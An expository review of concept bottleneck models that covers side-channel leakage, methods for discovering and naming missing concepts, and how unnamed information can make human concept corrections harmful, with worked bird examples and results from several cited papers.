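The new head has to be trained on the true values without the side channel, because inserting true values into the finished model can mislead. In the sunlight example, the original head would reverse the corrected wing colour in every sunlit photograph, and accuracy would fall from 100% to 90%. Verghese and colleagues prove that correcting a concept while the side channel stays fixed can increase a model's squared error by any amount, even if the side channel holds almost all the information that the concepts lack. So a drop in accuracy after such a correction is not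 evidence that the vocabulary is incomplete.

Testing with a stronger head requires hard or true concept values, because with soft scores the head might succeed by decoding leakage. In Debot and Marra's digit-addition experiment, neural heads could manage with almost no side channel, but a linear head could not. Another option is to keep the weak head and replace the side channel's output with a prediction made from the concepts alone. In the XOR example, a small network can compute u₁ and u₂ from the two concepts, so accuracy stays at 100%, which rules out a missing concept. Debot and Marra reject this substitution for measuring interpretability because it puts a neural network between the concepts and the answer. That objection does not apply when the only aim is to find out whether the concepts contain the information.

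Penalising the side channel tests whether the model relies on it more than it needs to. If reliance falls and accuracy hardly changes, as with the linear models on CelebA, the model did not need much of the side-channel information it was using. If accuracy falls too, the side channel was helping that model, but the penalty doesn't reveal whether it was replacing a concept, strengthening the head, repairing mistakes or exploiting a cue. Training can also fail to find a good solution that uses only the concepts, so a loss of accuracy does not prove that none exists.

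Shifted data can expose a spurious cue. If water and grass become equally common behind both species, a side channel that detects water can only guess between A and B, and accuracy on the 400 birds falls from 95% to 75%. With a side channel that detects tails, accuracy stays at 99%. The comparison has to use the full model's accuracy rather than the size of the gap. In the theorem's example, moving from b = 0.5 to b = −0.5 leaves the best rule unchanged (answer "yes" when the known concept is positive) but lowers its accuracy from 81% to 65%. The gap grows by 16 points, but a model that uses both concepts stays at 100%, so no spurious cue is involved.

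In a test on photographs, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that each concept refers to and measured the effect on a concept embedding model. The concept's score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034 on average, 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. The predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. This suggests that information from those parts reaches the answer through the vectors without showing in the scores. That information could be a copy of the named concept, which would point to habit, or something about the same part that the list doesn't name, such as the shape of a wing whose colour is listed. Blurring may also change an answer just by making the photograph look unusual.

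## How can the missing concepts be found and named?

If a missing concept is the best remaining explanation for a model's use of its side channel, researchers still have to identify it, because the side channel contains only numbers. Some try to translate those numbers into words. Others look for contradictions among the known concepts, which may indicate that one is missing.

A model can fill a gap in its concept vocabulary even when no one can name what fills it. In Marcou and colleagues' animal experiment, a linear head trained on the true values of the nine concepts reached 76.2% accuracy, while their model with 20 unnamed units reached 91.8%. The units must supply something that a linear head cannot get from those nine concepts. Marcou and colleagues suggest that the covariances between units and concepts might help identify what the units encode, and perhaps help discover missing concepts,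 but they leave both to future work.

### Turning residual vectors into words

An early method for naming the contents of a side channel comes from Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*. They start with a post-hoc CBM that uses CLIP embeddings and add a few unnamed vectors of the same length as the concept vectors. Let z be an image's embedding, C the concept vectors, U the unnamed vectors, and A and B the weights of two linear heads. The class totals are

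totals = A(Cz) + B(Uz)

The method then replaces the unnamed vectors with words, one at a time:

1. For each batch of images, train A to classify them from the named concepts alone. Then hold A fixed and train U and B to correct the remaining errors.
2. Remove one unnamed vector and add a new vector v to the concepts. It starts as the average of the existing concept vectors plus some noise.
3. Train v to reduce the classification error while pulling it towards words in a candidate bank. The bank contains nouns and adjectives from descriptions of photographs.
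4. Use the most similar candidate as the name, and repeat until no unnamed vectors remain.

A similarity loss pulls v towards words. The loss is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between v and its M nearest candidates. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Shang and colleagues chose M = 5 because v tended to get stuck at one unsuitable word when M was small and moved back and forth between words when M was large.

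A low similarity loss doesn't guarantee a good match with any single word. Suppose M is 2 and the only nearby candidates, "nectar" and "rough", are at right angles. A vector identical to "nectar" has an average similarity of 0.5, while a vector halfway between the two has a similarity of 0.71 to each, so the blend has the lower loss. If the final model keeps such a vector and labels it "nectar", the difference between the vector and the word can still carry unnamed information.

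The table compares accuracy before and after this process. The first five datasets are parts of LAD, a collection of photographs with labelled attributes. The linear probe uses the whole embedding without concepts.

| Dataset | Initial concepts | After discovery | Linear probe | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 78.97% | 89.79% | 94.32% | 70% |
| Electronics | 77.09% | 80.45% | 86.61% | 35% |
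| Fruits | 43.56% | 66.24% | 73.93% | 75% |
| Hairstyles | 14.29% | 38.62% | 49.24% | 70% |
| Vehicles | 75.48% | 83.01% | 86.71% | 67% |
| CUB (birds) | 59.87% | 62.43% | 72.14% | 21% |

On all five LAD datasets, the expanded list also outperformed a CBM trained on human attribute labels, but it did not on the bird dataset, where that CBM reached 65.13%. Shang and colleagues suggest that common words cannot capture the subtle differences between species, and they call building a candidate bank for such tasks an open problem.

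Adding a few concepts can be enough to bring a model's accuracy close to that of a linear probe. With 10 discovered concepts added to an initial list of 237, the model reached 88.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 88.6% for the linear probe. With 15 added to 372 on CIFAR-100, it reached 67.9%, against 70.0% for the probe. When Shang and colleagues added increasing numbers of residual vectors to another concept model on CIFAR-10, accuracy levelled off at around 15 vectors.

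Two of the discovered concepts were "nectar", which helped separate honeybees from dragonflies, and "rough", which helped separate hawthorns from peaches. A person can check whether a fruit looks rough. "Nectar" is more doubtful. Shang and colleagues explain that honeybees often gather nectar from flowers, so the score might respond to a flower in the background instead of the insect.

### Starting from the network's own features

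More recent methods find useful features first and name them afterwards. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large list of features and reconstructs each embedding from only a few of them. A person or another model can then look at the images that activate each feature and propose a name.

To name a feature, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, give GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate it and ten that do not. Half of the inactive images are random and half resemble the active ones, so the name has to reflect a fairly specific difference. They treat the name as a hypothesis, so the language model labels about 1,000 images for each concept, and they train a new concept predictor on those labels rather than using the feature itself as the concept score.

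If a feature responds to wet feathers but is named "dark feathers", a predictor trained on correct labels for that name will learn to predict dark feathers. But the labelling prompt also contains the 25 images that activate the feature most strongly, so the language model could label images by what those 25 have in common instead of by the name. De Santis and colleagues report that their method is more accurate than earlier concept bottleneck models when each decision uses a similar number of concepts.

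Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, come closer to the incremental approach. They begin with a black-box model and an empty list of concepts, and each round adds the feature that best explains what the list still misses. Let R be the black-box outputs minus the best linear prediction of them from the features chosen so far. If cⱼ lists the activations of feature j on every image, its score is

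sⱼ = ‖cⱼᵀR‖ ÷ ‖cⱼ‖

The invented species A and B both have red wings and long beaks, so with only those concepts the best prediction for "species A" is 0.5 for every bird. If the black-box output is 1 for A and 0 for B, the remainder is 0.5 for every A and −0.5 for every B. The table applies the formula to two birds of each species.

| Feature | Activation on A, A, B, B | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Red wing | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
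| Forked tail | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.71 |
| Bright sky | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Water in the background | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.71 |

"Forked tail" scores higher than "red wing" because the list already covers wing colour. But it scores the same as "water in the background", which happens to appear in both examples of A. Before scoring, the method keeps only features active in parts of the image that the black-box model uses and the concept model does not. This step removes irrelevant features, but it doesn't remove the water if the black-box model relies on it.

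Naming comes last, when only a few dozen features remain. Stammer and colleagues recommend running automated tests that edit or generate images, for example to find out whether a feature responds to colour or shape, and then having a person check the results. They warn that even a correctly named concept may be a shortcut.

Their survey of related methods includes two for text. One repeatedly shows a language model examples the classifier got wrong and asks for new concepts. The other, CT-CBM (2025), adds concepts until a residual branch stops improving.

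### Contradictions among known concepts

A contradiction between known concepts may be a sign that another concept is missing, even before anyone tries to name what the side channel contains. Parisini and colleagues look for such contradictions by measuring concept frustration. In their flat-Earth example, the known concepts are the distances to the two poles, one of which should increase as the other decreases, and the missing concept is depth.

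In the model, the Earth is a sphere of radius 1, and the distances to the two poles are measured parallel to its surface at the traveller's current depth. On the equator, each pole is π/2 ≈ 1.57 away. Halfway down to the centre, the traveller is on a sphere of radius 0.5, and each distance is about 0.79. To someone who knows nothing about depth, it makes no sense that both distances fell at once.

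Parisini and colleagues test for this pattern with triplets of two known concepts and one unnamed feature from a sparse autoencoder. Let Z be the similarity between the known concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to the feature. The triplet is frustrated if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂)

The two distances oppose each other, so Z is negative. Depth opposes both, so S₁ and S₂ are negative and their product is positive. Z and S₁S₂ have different signs, so the triplet is frustrated. Two quantities that both oppose a third should align with each other, but these two distances do not.

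Such a triplet is logically possible. For example, three quantities can each have a correlation of −0.3 with the other two. A frustrated triplet is therefore a reason to investigate a feature, but it doesn't prove that the vocabulary is wrong.

The score for a pair of known concepts is the largest value of |S₁ × S₂| among the features that frustrate it, or zero if none do. For example, a feature with S₁ = −0.5 and S₂ = −0.4 scores 0.2. The overall score is the average over all pairs. Geometry limits a pair's score to (1 − |Z|)/2, where Z is the similarity between the two known concepts, so the score can never exceed 0.5. The limit is lower for more strongly opposed concepts, and a pair with a similarity of −0.9 can score at most 0.05.

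### Why the similarities depend on the task

An embedding contains a great deal that has nothing to do with the task, and two concepts can look alike or opposed because of it. Parisini and colleagues therefore train a black-box model on the task and weight the similarities by what affects its answer. Their weights form the matrix

F = average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ

Here p is the black-box model's probability for "yes", and g lists how much its raw output changes when each entry of the embedding changes. The average covers only inputs with p between 0.2 and 0.8, where the answer is uncertain and small changes matter most. The similarity between two vectors a and b is then

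aᵀFb ÷ √(aᵀFa × bᵀFb)

Suppose a known concept has the vector (1, 2) and a feature has (1, −2). Their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, so they appear opposed. If the answer depends only on the first entry, where both vectors have a 1, their weighted similarity is +1.

Parisini and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated search for treasure, with 50 simulations on a round Earth and 50 on a flat one. The average weighted score was 0.198 on the round Earth and 0.126 on the flat one (p < 0.01). Ordinary similarities showed no significant difference. The researchers expected no frustration on the flat Earth, because depth does not affect the two distances there. Since the flat Earth still scored 0.126, a positive score is not enough to show frustration and has to be compared with a baseline.

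They also computed the score on their 600 artificial datasets, 200 for each of three relationships between the known and hidden concepts. The average score was 0.016 when the hidden concepts were independent of the known ones, 0.028 when they reinforced the known relationships, and 0.037 when they contradicted them. The difference between the last two was significant (p < 0.0001), but reinforcing concepts still raised the score more than half as much as contradicting ones did. A high score may therefore mean only that hidden concepts are correlated with known ones.

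The synthetic task's data are Gaussian and its label depends on a weighted sum of concepts, so the best possible classifier depends on a single weighted sum of the embedding's entries. That classifier's g would point along the same line for every input, and every weighted similarity would be 1 or −1. S₁ × S₂ would then always have the same sign as Z, so the score would be exactly zero in all 600 datasets. The positive scores arose because the trained black-box networks differed from this ideal classifier. These scores may still be a useful signal, but they depend on how a particular network learned the task as well as on how the concepts are related.

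### Sarcastic headlines, gulls and terns

The tests on real data used 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic, and 887 photographs of gulls and terns. For the headlines, the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which tend to oppose each other. The omitted concept was the intensity of the sentiment, which rises with both. For the birds, the known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the omitted concept was a solid wing pattern.

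For each task, Parisini and colleagues trained one CBM with the two known concepts and another with all three. They measured frustration only between the two known concepts.

| Task | Frustration: two concepts | Frustration: three concepts | p-value | Accuracy: two concepts | Accuracy: three concepts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.0488 | 72.8% | 80.5% | 0.058 |
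| Gulls and terns | 0.068 | 0.006 | 0.0488 | 63.9% | 75.5% | 0.097 |

Adding the omitted concept lowered frustration in both tasks, but both p-values were 0.0488, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Parisini and colleagues compared the models on ten different splits of the data, using a test that ranks the ten differences by size. With ten differences and no ties, this test can produce only certain p-values, which makes the identical results less surprising. The largest possible value below 0.05 is 0.0488 and the next one up is 0.064, so a slightly different ranking would have made either result non-significant. The ten training sets also overlap heavily, which the test doesn't take into account. The accuracy gains are large on average but vary so much between splits that neither is significant.

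The researchers also knew in advance which concept was missing. They chose each omitted concept because it formed a frustrated triplet with the other two, then showed that including it reduced the frustration. This supports the idea that a missing concept can distort how a model represents the known ones, but it does not show that the method can find a concept nobody has thought of. To show that, someone would have to start with the feature that causes the most frustration, name it without knowing what was omitted, and check whether the name was right. Adding an unrelated third concept as a control would also help, because any additional concept might change the score.

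### What a new name should achieve

Methods for finding concepts often stop when accuracy has recovered. *AnyBottle*, for example, can stop once its accuracy is close enough to the black-box model's. This is a sensible way to limit the length of a list, but recovered accuracy is weak evidence that the names are right, since a long enough list of random phrases can also recover most of it.

Suppose there are three candidate names for the concept missing from the example of the 400 invented birds. Without any of them, accuracy is 75%. "Senate" is a meaningless label for a score that responds to the tail. Water appears behind 90% of the As and 10% of the Bs.

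| New name | Accuracy with the model's score | Accuracy with people's labels | Accuracy with the model's score when backgrounds are mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forked tail | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Senate | 99% | 75% | 99% |
| Water in the background | 95% | 95% | 75% |

All three names recover most of the lost accuracy. But "senate" adds nothing when people apply the word themselves, because they would answer "no" for every bird. "Water in the background" is easy to understand and fails only when the backgrounds change.

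A new name should therefore predict the answer on fresh data, including data in which likely spurious cues have changed. The fresh data must not influence the choice of name. If someone tests 1,000 useless candidates and accepts any with a p-value below 0.05, about 50 will pass by chance.

People should also be able to recognise the concept. One test is to give the name to people who have not seen the model's scores, ask them to label new images, and check whether they agree with each other and with the model. De Santis and colleagues point out that automatically generated lists can include words such as "spicy" and "loud", which nobody can check in a photograph. Labels from a language model are useful for training but can't replace this test, because they don't show whether people understand the concept.

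Tapli and colleagues propose a check that does not require a trained CBM. They convert the concept scores for each image or class into proportions and measure their entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out. This can help rule out an unsuitable concept list, but it does not show that the prominent concepts are named correctly.

Finally, the new concept should reduce the model's reliance on its side channel. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) can measure this, but in the incremental residual method it can rise even if the concept's name is nonsense. That method moves a vector from the unnamed list to the named one, so disabling the side channel no longer disables that vector. To rule this out, SIS has to be measured with a hard score for the new concept or a value supplied by a person. If the improvement disappears, it came from information that the name does not describe.

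Reliance on the side channel may also stay high after someone adds the right concept. A model that has already learned to use an unnamed unit for the tail can keep using it after "forked tail" is added to the concept list. A fair comparison requires training the models with and without the new concept under the same penalty for using the side channel.

### When part of the residual has no name

Researchers may not find satisfactory names for some of the residual, perhaps because the candidate bank is limited, as Shang and colleagues suspect for the birds, or because the set of features is poor. *AnyBottle* tracks how much of the variation in the black-box outputs the selected features explain, which cannot exceed what the whole pool of features explains. If the named features explain 70% and the whole pool explains 90%, more work on naming could help only with the 20% that lies in features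 without satisfactory names. The method has not isolated the remaining 10% in any feature.

The rest may not be a concept in any useful sense. It could come from concept errors, a weak head or a spurious cue, or it could be many small effects, each too weak to be worth naming.

If the residual still predicted the answer on new data, reappeared in separately trained models and remained after controlling for these explanations, that would be good evidence that the model uses something the tested vocabulary lacks. People might still be able to understand it. De Santis and colleagues cite research in which people extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, so a concept can be learnable even if it has no established name. Claiming that people can't understand the missing concept would require evidence that they studied examples of the residual and still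 failed to recognise it in new cases.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that keeps an unnamed remainder alongside its known and discovered concepts, because performance fell substantially without it.

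## Do hidden channels defeat human oversight of a concept model?

A person overseeing a concept model can read its concepts to see why it gave an answer and correct any that are wrong. Critics of leakage and side channels argue that unnamed information undermines both.

The concepts don't explain an answer if something else helped cause it. For example, a model might list "red wing" and "long beak" for two invented bird species, A and B, and use a side channel to tell them apart by their tails. When it mistakes a B for an A, a person who checks the list will find both concepts correct and nothing to fix.

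Setting a concept to its true value can make the model's answer wrong. Suppose there is no side channel, and the "red wing" score encodes information about the tail instead, as in the first section (about 0.95 for A and 0.80 for B, with a threshold of 0.88). If someone sees that a bird of species B has a red wing and sets the score to 1, the model's answer changes from B to A. If they set the concepts to their true values for all 400 birds, accuracy falls from 90% to 75%, because the corrections overwrite the information about the tail.

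A side channel avoids that problem because its units keep their values when someone corrects a concept, but those units may still encode the old wing colour.

### When unnamed information might be benign

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that these failures are avoidable. He first claims that real concept sets are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and it is hard to predict which concepts a task will need. Even concept models that use machine-generated lists tend to be less accurate than black-box models. He also assumes that users will not accept a large loss of accuracy, such as the drop from 73.31% to 47.61% in his bird experiment. If so, the head needs some information that the concepts lack, and designers should control that information instead of trying to remove it.

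He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Both depend on splitting what the head receives for concept i into C̄ᵢ, the part that a correction changes, and Rᵢ, the remainder. In a hybrid CBM, C̄ᵢ is the concept's score, and Rᵢ is the free units, which all the concepts share.

- Sufficiency means that the remainder holds everything the input reveals about the label beyond the concepts: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C).
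- Localisation means that the part a correction changes still supplies the concept's own contribution: I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ). Here C₋ᵢ stands for the true values of all the other concepts, and Ĉ₋ᵢ for what the head receives for them.

In the bird example, the two concepts leave half a bit of uncertainty about the species, and the tail resolves it. A free unit that records the tail therefore meets the first condition.

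For the second condition, suppose that species C and D have either kind of tail equally often. Once the beak length is known, the true wing colour adds 0.69 bits of information about the species. If the free unit records only the tail, the "red wing" score also adds 0.69 bits to the information in the head's other inputs, so localisation holds. If a second free unit copies the wing colour, the score adds nothing, and localisation fails. A head could then predict the species without using the score, in which case correcting the score would have no effect.

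Both conditions use mutual information, which does not depend on whether the information comes from a tail or a pond. A unit that detects water could therefore meet the sufficiency condition if the photographs cut off the tails. "Benign" here means compatible with accuracy and correction, which is a weaker property than trustworthiness.

The conditions also do not guarantee that corrections work. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that this depends on the head too, because a hybrid CBM may keep its named and unnamed parts separate while its head hardly uses the named part. He therefore presents benign leakage as necessary but not sufficient for a model that is both accurate and correctable.

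### The loss with every concept corrected

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga uses the penalty that he added to his hybrid bird model. This loss, L_int, is the error on the answer when every named concept has its true value and the unnamed information stays as the network computed it:

L_int = average of −log p(y | C,R)

Here p is the probability that the head gives to the correct label y. Training adds L_int, multiplied by a weight, to the usual joint loss.

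He proves that minimising L_int is equivalent to maximising the information in the sufficiency condition, under idealised assumptions. If the head gives exactly the right probabilities, its average error equals the uncertainty that remains:

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

H(Y|C) depends only on the data, so training can reduce the error only by raising I(Y;R|C). That term cannot exceed I(Y;X|C), because the network computes R from the input. In the bird example, the error starts at half a bit and reaches zero when the free unit records the tail perfectly.

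The proof assumes that the head can represent the right probabilities and that a correction leaves R unchanged. The heads in the experiments are linear, so they may be unable to use some of the information in R, in which case the equivalence is only approximate.

L_int does not directly enforce localisation. A free unit that copies the wing colour doesn't raise the loss, because the head can ignore it. Espinosa Zarlenga expects training to avoid such copies because networks favour simple solutions, but his proof does not cover this.

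### What his evidence can detect

His main evidence is a set of intervention curves, which plot a model's accuracy against the share of concepts that a simulated person has corrected. He used the 22-concept bird task and corrected one group of related concepts at a time. Without L_int, corrections did not improve the accuracy of some leaky models, including a hybrid CBM with 500 free units and a concept embedding model trained without random corrections. When he trained the same kinds of model with all 112 concepts, corrections did improve their accuracy, though only slightly for the concept embedding model, so the incomplete concept list seems to be part of the cause.

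Adding L_int also made these models respond to corrections when they had 22 concepts. After several corrections, the hybrid was more accurate than an independent CBM with every concept corrected. This is good evidence against the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. It also confirms that the free units contribute to the hybrid's accuracy, because the independent CBM did not reach that accuracy even with the true values of all 22 concepts.

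The result depends on where the unnamed information is stored. In the animal task with nine concepts, joint CBMs trained with L_int were more accurate than independent CBMs before any correction, but their accuracy dropped when corrections began. These models can carry extra information only in their concept scores, so each correction overwrites some of it, as in the "red wing" example.

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that leakage need not make a model less interpretable. He points out that the hybrid and the independent CBM predict concepts about equally well (an average AUC of 93.65% against 93.90%) and that their largest weights mostly overlap (4.31 of the top five). He asks why anyone should call one model interpretable and not the other.

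We can't answer that question from these two measures because neither shows what the unnamed units do. AUC depends only on the 22 concept scores, so it would stay the same even if the head relied entirely on the 500 unnamed units.

The overlap in weights takes free units into account only when they reach the top five. Suppose the head for one species gives five concepts a weight of 2 each and 500 free units a weight of 0.05 each. If every input is 1, the concepts add 5 × 2 = 10 to the total and the free units add 500 × 0.05 = 25. The free units contribute more than twice as much as the concepts, even though the top five inputs by weight are all named concepts.

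The intervention curves are more informative because they show that the head responds to the concepts. But they are averages, so if a correction fixes the answer for ten birds and makes it wrong for four, the curve shows only a net gain of six. The labels may also make corrections look more useful than they would be in practice. Espinosa Zarlenga used the voted bird labels, so some corrections supply facts about the species that a person could not see in the picture.

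Switching off the free units would be a more direct test. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that claims about lost interpretability often cannot be tested because they lack a measurable definition of interpretability. Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) provides one, but Espinosa Zarlenga does not report it for the hybrid. Kalampalikis and colleagues consider some check of this kind crucial for any model with a black-box side channel. In their experiments, models with little dropout on the side channel stopped relying mainly on their concepts once roughly 40% of them were missing.

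Even SIS would not tell an overseer whether the unnamed units detect tails or ponds.

When the concepts are incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain a correct answer either. But its answer depends only on the concepts it lists, so a person who knows the head can trace every mistake to a wrong concept or to the head. A mistake by the hybrid may instead come from a unit that nobody can read.

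### A true correction that makes the answer worse

In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues published a partial reply to this defence, with Espinosa Zarlenga as a co-author. They define intervention harm as the increase in a model's average error after someone replaces a set S of predicted concepts with their true values:

harm of S = average error with S corrected − average error with nothing corrected

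A negative value means the corrections helped. They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

The proof uses one named concept and one unnamed fact. In a version with birds, each bird scores 1 point for a red wing and 3 points for a long tail. The two features are independent, and each is present half the time. Only "red wing" is a named concept. The model also has one free unit, which is 1 if exactly one of the *predicted* red wing and the long tail is present, and 0 otherwise. The head can then recover the tail feature by comparing the unit with the predicted wing, since the tail is long exactly when they differ.

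This works as long as the head compares the unit with the same prediction the network used to compute it. When someone corrects the wing prediction, the unit doesn't change, so the head gets the tail wrong. The table shows every case where the model predicted the wing incorrectly.

| Bird | True score | Predicted red wing | Free unit | Answer before correction | Answer after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
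| Red wing, short tail | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Red wing, long tail | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| No red wing, short tail | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| No red wing, long tail | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

In every row, the person fixes a real mistake, and the error in the answer grows from 1 point to 3 points.

The model nevertheless comes close to meeting both conditions. If it misjudges 1% of wings, the free unit supplies 0.92 of the 1 bit that the concept leaves out, and this approaches the full bit as mistakes become rarer. It meets the localisation condition exactly, because the predicted wing adds 1 bit to what the free unit reveals about the score, as much as the true wing supplies alone. The conditions measure how much information each part adds, but not whether the head will still read the free unit correctly after a correction.

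In general, if the tail is worth b points and the model misjudges the wing with probability p, the correction raises the average squared error from p to b²p. For any p above zero, the harm grows without limit as b increases.

"Arbitrarily large" sounds more alarming than it is, because raising b also stretches the scale of the scores. Their variance is (1 + b²)/4, so the harm as a share of that variance is

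4p(b² − 1) ÷ (b² + 1)

The harm, as a share of the variance, is always below 4p, so with 1% of wings misjudged it stays below 4%, however many points the tail is worth. The share of wrong answers doesn't change, since the same 1% of birds have a wrong score before and after the correction. The theorem is a serious result for oversight because of what happens to those birds, not because of the size of the average harm.

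It also leaves much of the earlier defence intact, since Espinosa Zarlenga had already said that the two conditions could not guarantee useful corrections without some assumption about the head. L_int would penalise this model for the errors it makes when given the true wing colour, and the model could remove those errors by letting the free unit record the tail directly, so the example does not show that L_int fails.

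### Correcting some concepts but not others

L_int covers only the case where a person corrects every concept. A model may have hundreds of concepts, and a person is likely to check only a few. Verghese and colleagues therefore distinguish *endpoint harm*, which remains after all the concepts have been corrected, from *partial harm*, which occurs when only some have been.

Two mistakes that cancel out are enough to cause partial harm. Suppose a bird's score is the number of features it has out of "red wing" and "long beak". The bird has a red wing and a short beak, but the model predicts the opposite for both, so its score of 1 is still correct. Correcting only the wing raises the score to 2, and then correcting the beak brings it back to 1. L_int would not detect this problem, because the model's score is right once both concepts are corrected. The example involves no leakage or side channel,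 so partial harm is not in itself a sign of hidden information.

Verghese and colleagues add a second loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse:

L_mono = average of max(0, error after one more correction − error before it)

During training, a random set of concepts is corrected first, then another random concept, and the errors before and after the second correction are compared. The maximum applies to each example separately. If the correction raises the error by 0.1 on one photograph and lowers it by 0.3 on another, the average error falls, but L_mono is still 0.05. The loss can change the free units and the head but not the concept predictions, because a model could otherwise reduce the penalty by making its concepts less accurate.

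They first tested both losses on artificial data, where each model had only five named concepts, so they could check all 32 possible sets of corrections and all 120 orders in which a person could make them. With neither loss, 84% of the orders led through a harmful state. L_int made endpoint harm negative but left partial harm, and adding L_mono reduced the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. Giving the unnamed concepts more weight in the task increased endpoint harm and the share of harmful orders, but not the largest partial harm.

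For the birds, they drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts and used the original labels for each photograph. On each set they trained three hybrid CBMs with 32 free units: one with neither new loss, one with L_int and one with both losses. Fifty concepts can be ordered in far too many ways to check them all, so they sampled 512 orders and used the same ones for every model.

With L_int alone, 91.2% of the sampled orders still passed through a harmful state, compared with 51.4% with both losses. An order counts as harmful if *any* state along it has an average error more than 0.00000001 above the starting error, so almost any increase above the starting error counts. But a correction that raises the error does not count if earlier corrections had already lowered it enough to offset the increase.

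These percentages are easier to interpret alongside the sizes of the harms. The error is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct species. The last column of the table shows how each change in average error would alter a probability of 50%.

| Training and corrections | Change in average error | A probability of 50% would become |
|---|---|---|
| Neither loss, all 50 concepts corrected | +0.0198 | 49.0% |
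| L_int, all 50 concepts corrected | −0.0019 | 50.1% |
| L_int, worst partial correction | +0.0054 | 49.7% |
| Both losses, worst partial correction | +0.0004 | 49.98% |

Each figure is an average over the 80 concept sets. The "worst partial correction" is the most harmful state that a model reached in any of its 512 orders. On average, the harms with L_int were very common but very small.

A few photographs can be seriously harmed even when the average harm is small. If 1% of the 2,374 test images accounted for the whole increase of 0.0054, the error on each of those images would rise by 0.54, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 29%. An overseer deals with individual cases, so the distribution of harm matters as much as the average.

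In the second row, L_int has removed the harm, but a person who supplies the true value of all 50 concepts reduces the model's average error by only 0.0019. By contrast, the curves in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiment rise, though he used voted labels, a larger weight on L_int and a different image network. The original labels also contain mistakes, so some of the corrections that Verghese and colleagues simulated were probably wrong.

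The new losses had little effect on accuracy. The three kinds of model identified 77.94%, 78.21% and 78.11% of the species correctly. L_int made the concept predictions, the part of the model that a person reads, slightly worse. It raised their mean squared error from 0.1410 to 0.1558, and adding L_mono brought the error down to 0.1461.

Bird models with less complete concept sets showed more harm of every kind. Verghese and colleagues suggest that such a model has to rely more on its free units, and that its head learns which scores and units occur together. A correction can then create a combination that never appeared in training. This explanation is plausible, but all the models in the experiment had free units. A comparison with ordinary CBMs on the same concept sets would show how much of the partial harm comes from the unnamed information and how much from mistakes that cancel out.

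L_mono also prepares a model for corrections made in random order, but real overseers choose which concepts to check, perhaps starting with the ones that look most doubtful. Verghese and colleagues leave tests of such choices to future work.

### Leakage poisoning

Corrections should be most useful when an input is unusual. For example, a radiologist can often read a noisy x-ray that confuses a model, and could supply the concepts by hand. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that unnamed information can spoil corrections on such inputs.

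In an ordinary CBM, correcting every concept replaces every score with a fixed value. The head receives the same input for a noisy photograph as for a clear one, so its accuracy is the same for both. A side channel's value still depends on the photograph after the corrections. If the tail unit stayed between −1 and 1 in training and noise pushes it to 20, it can outweigh every concept the person corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

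They propose a minimum standard called bounded intervenability. After a person corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible guess from those concepts alone, whatever has happened to the input. Among the 400 invented birds, someone who knows only the beak length can identify the species 50% of the time, and someone who knows both concepts can identify it 75% of the time. If a model scores below 75% on noisy photographs after both concepts are corrected, it would be more accurate using only the concepts and ignoring the photograph.

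To test this, they turned random pixels black or white. With a quarter of the bird concepts, the concept embedding model reached 74.4% accuracy on clean images. With 5% of the pixels corrupted, it reached 24.1% before any corrections. Even after every concept was corrected, its accuracy on noisy images stayed below the level for clean ones, and a plot of the head's inputs still showed noisy and clean images in separate groups.

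Their remedy, MixCEM, gives each concept two fixed vectors, one for present and one for absent, and adds an adjustment that depends on the image. The adjustment is the side channel, and its strength depends on how certain the model is about the concept:

vector for the concept = fixed vector + (1 − H(p)) × adjustment

Here p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) is its uncertainty in bits. The model keeps 92% of the adjustment at p = 0.99, 53% at p = 0.9, and none at p = 0.5. Concept predictions tend to be less certain for noisy images, so the side channel is weaker when it is most likely to mislead. Training also includes a loss similar to L_int but without the adjustments, which trains the head to work from the fixed vectors and the true concepts alone.

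On clean bird images with the reduced concept list, MixCEM was as accurate as the concept embedding model (74.5%), though its concept predictions were slightly worse. With 5% of the pixels corrupted, its accuracy before corrections was 29.7%, so it was far from robust. Its advantage was larger after people corrected its concepts. On noisy animal photographs with few concepts, it improved on the concept embedding model by up to about 48%. Of the models with a bypass, only MixCEM usually met the minimum standard, which was estimated with a separate network that saw only the corrected concepts. It fell short on CIFAR-10 and, briefly, on CelebA, where Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues blame unreliable concept labels.

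MixCEM cannot help when the noise is so bad that the person can't recognise the concept either. When the concept set is incomplete, corrections also do not always bring accuracy back to its level on clean images. The side channel may be another weakness because it fades only when the model is uncertain. If the model is confident about a concept in an unusual image, most of the side channel's adjustment remains.

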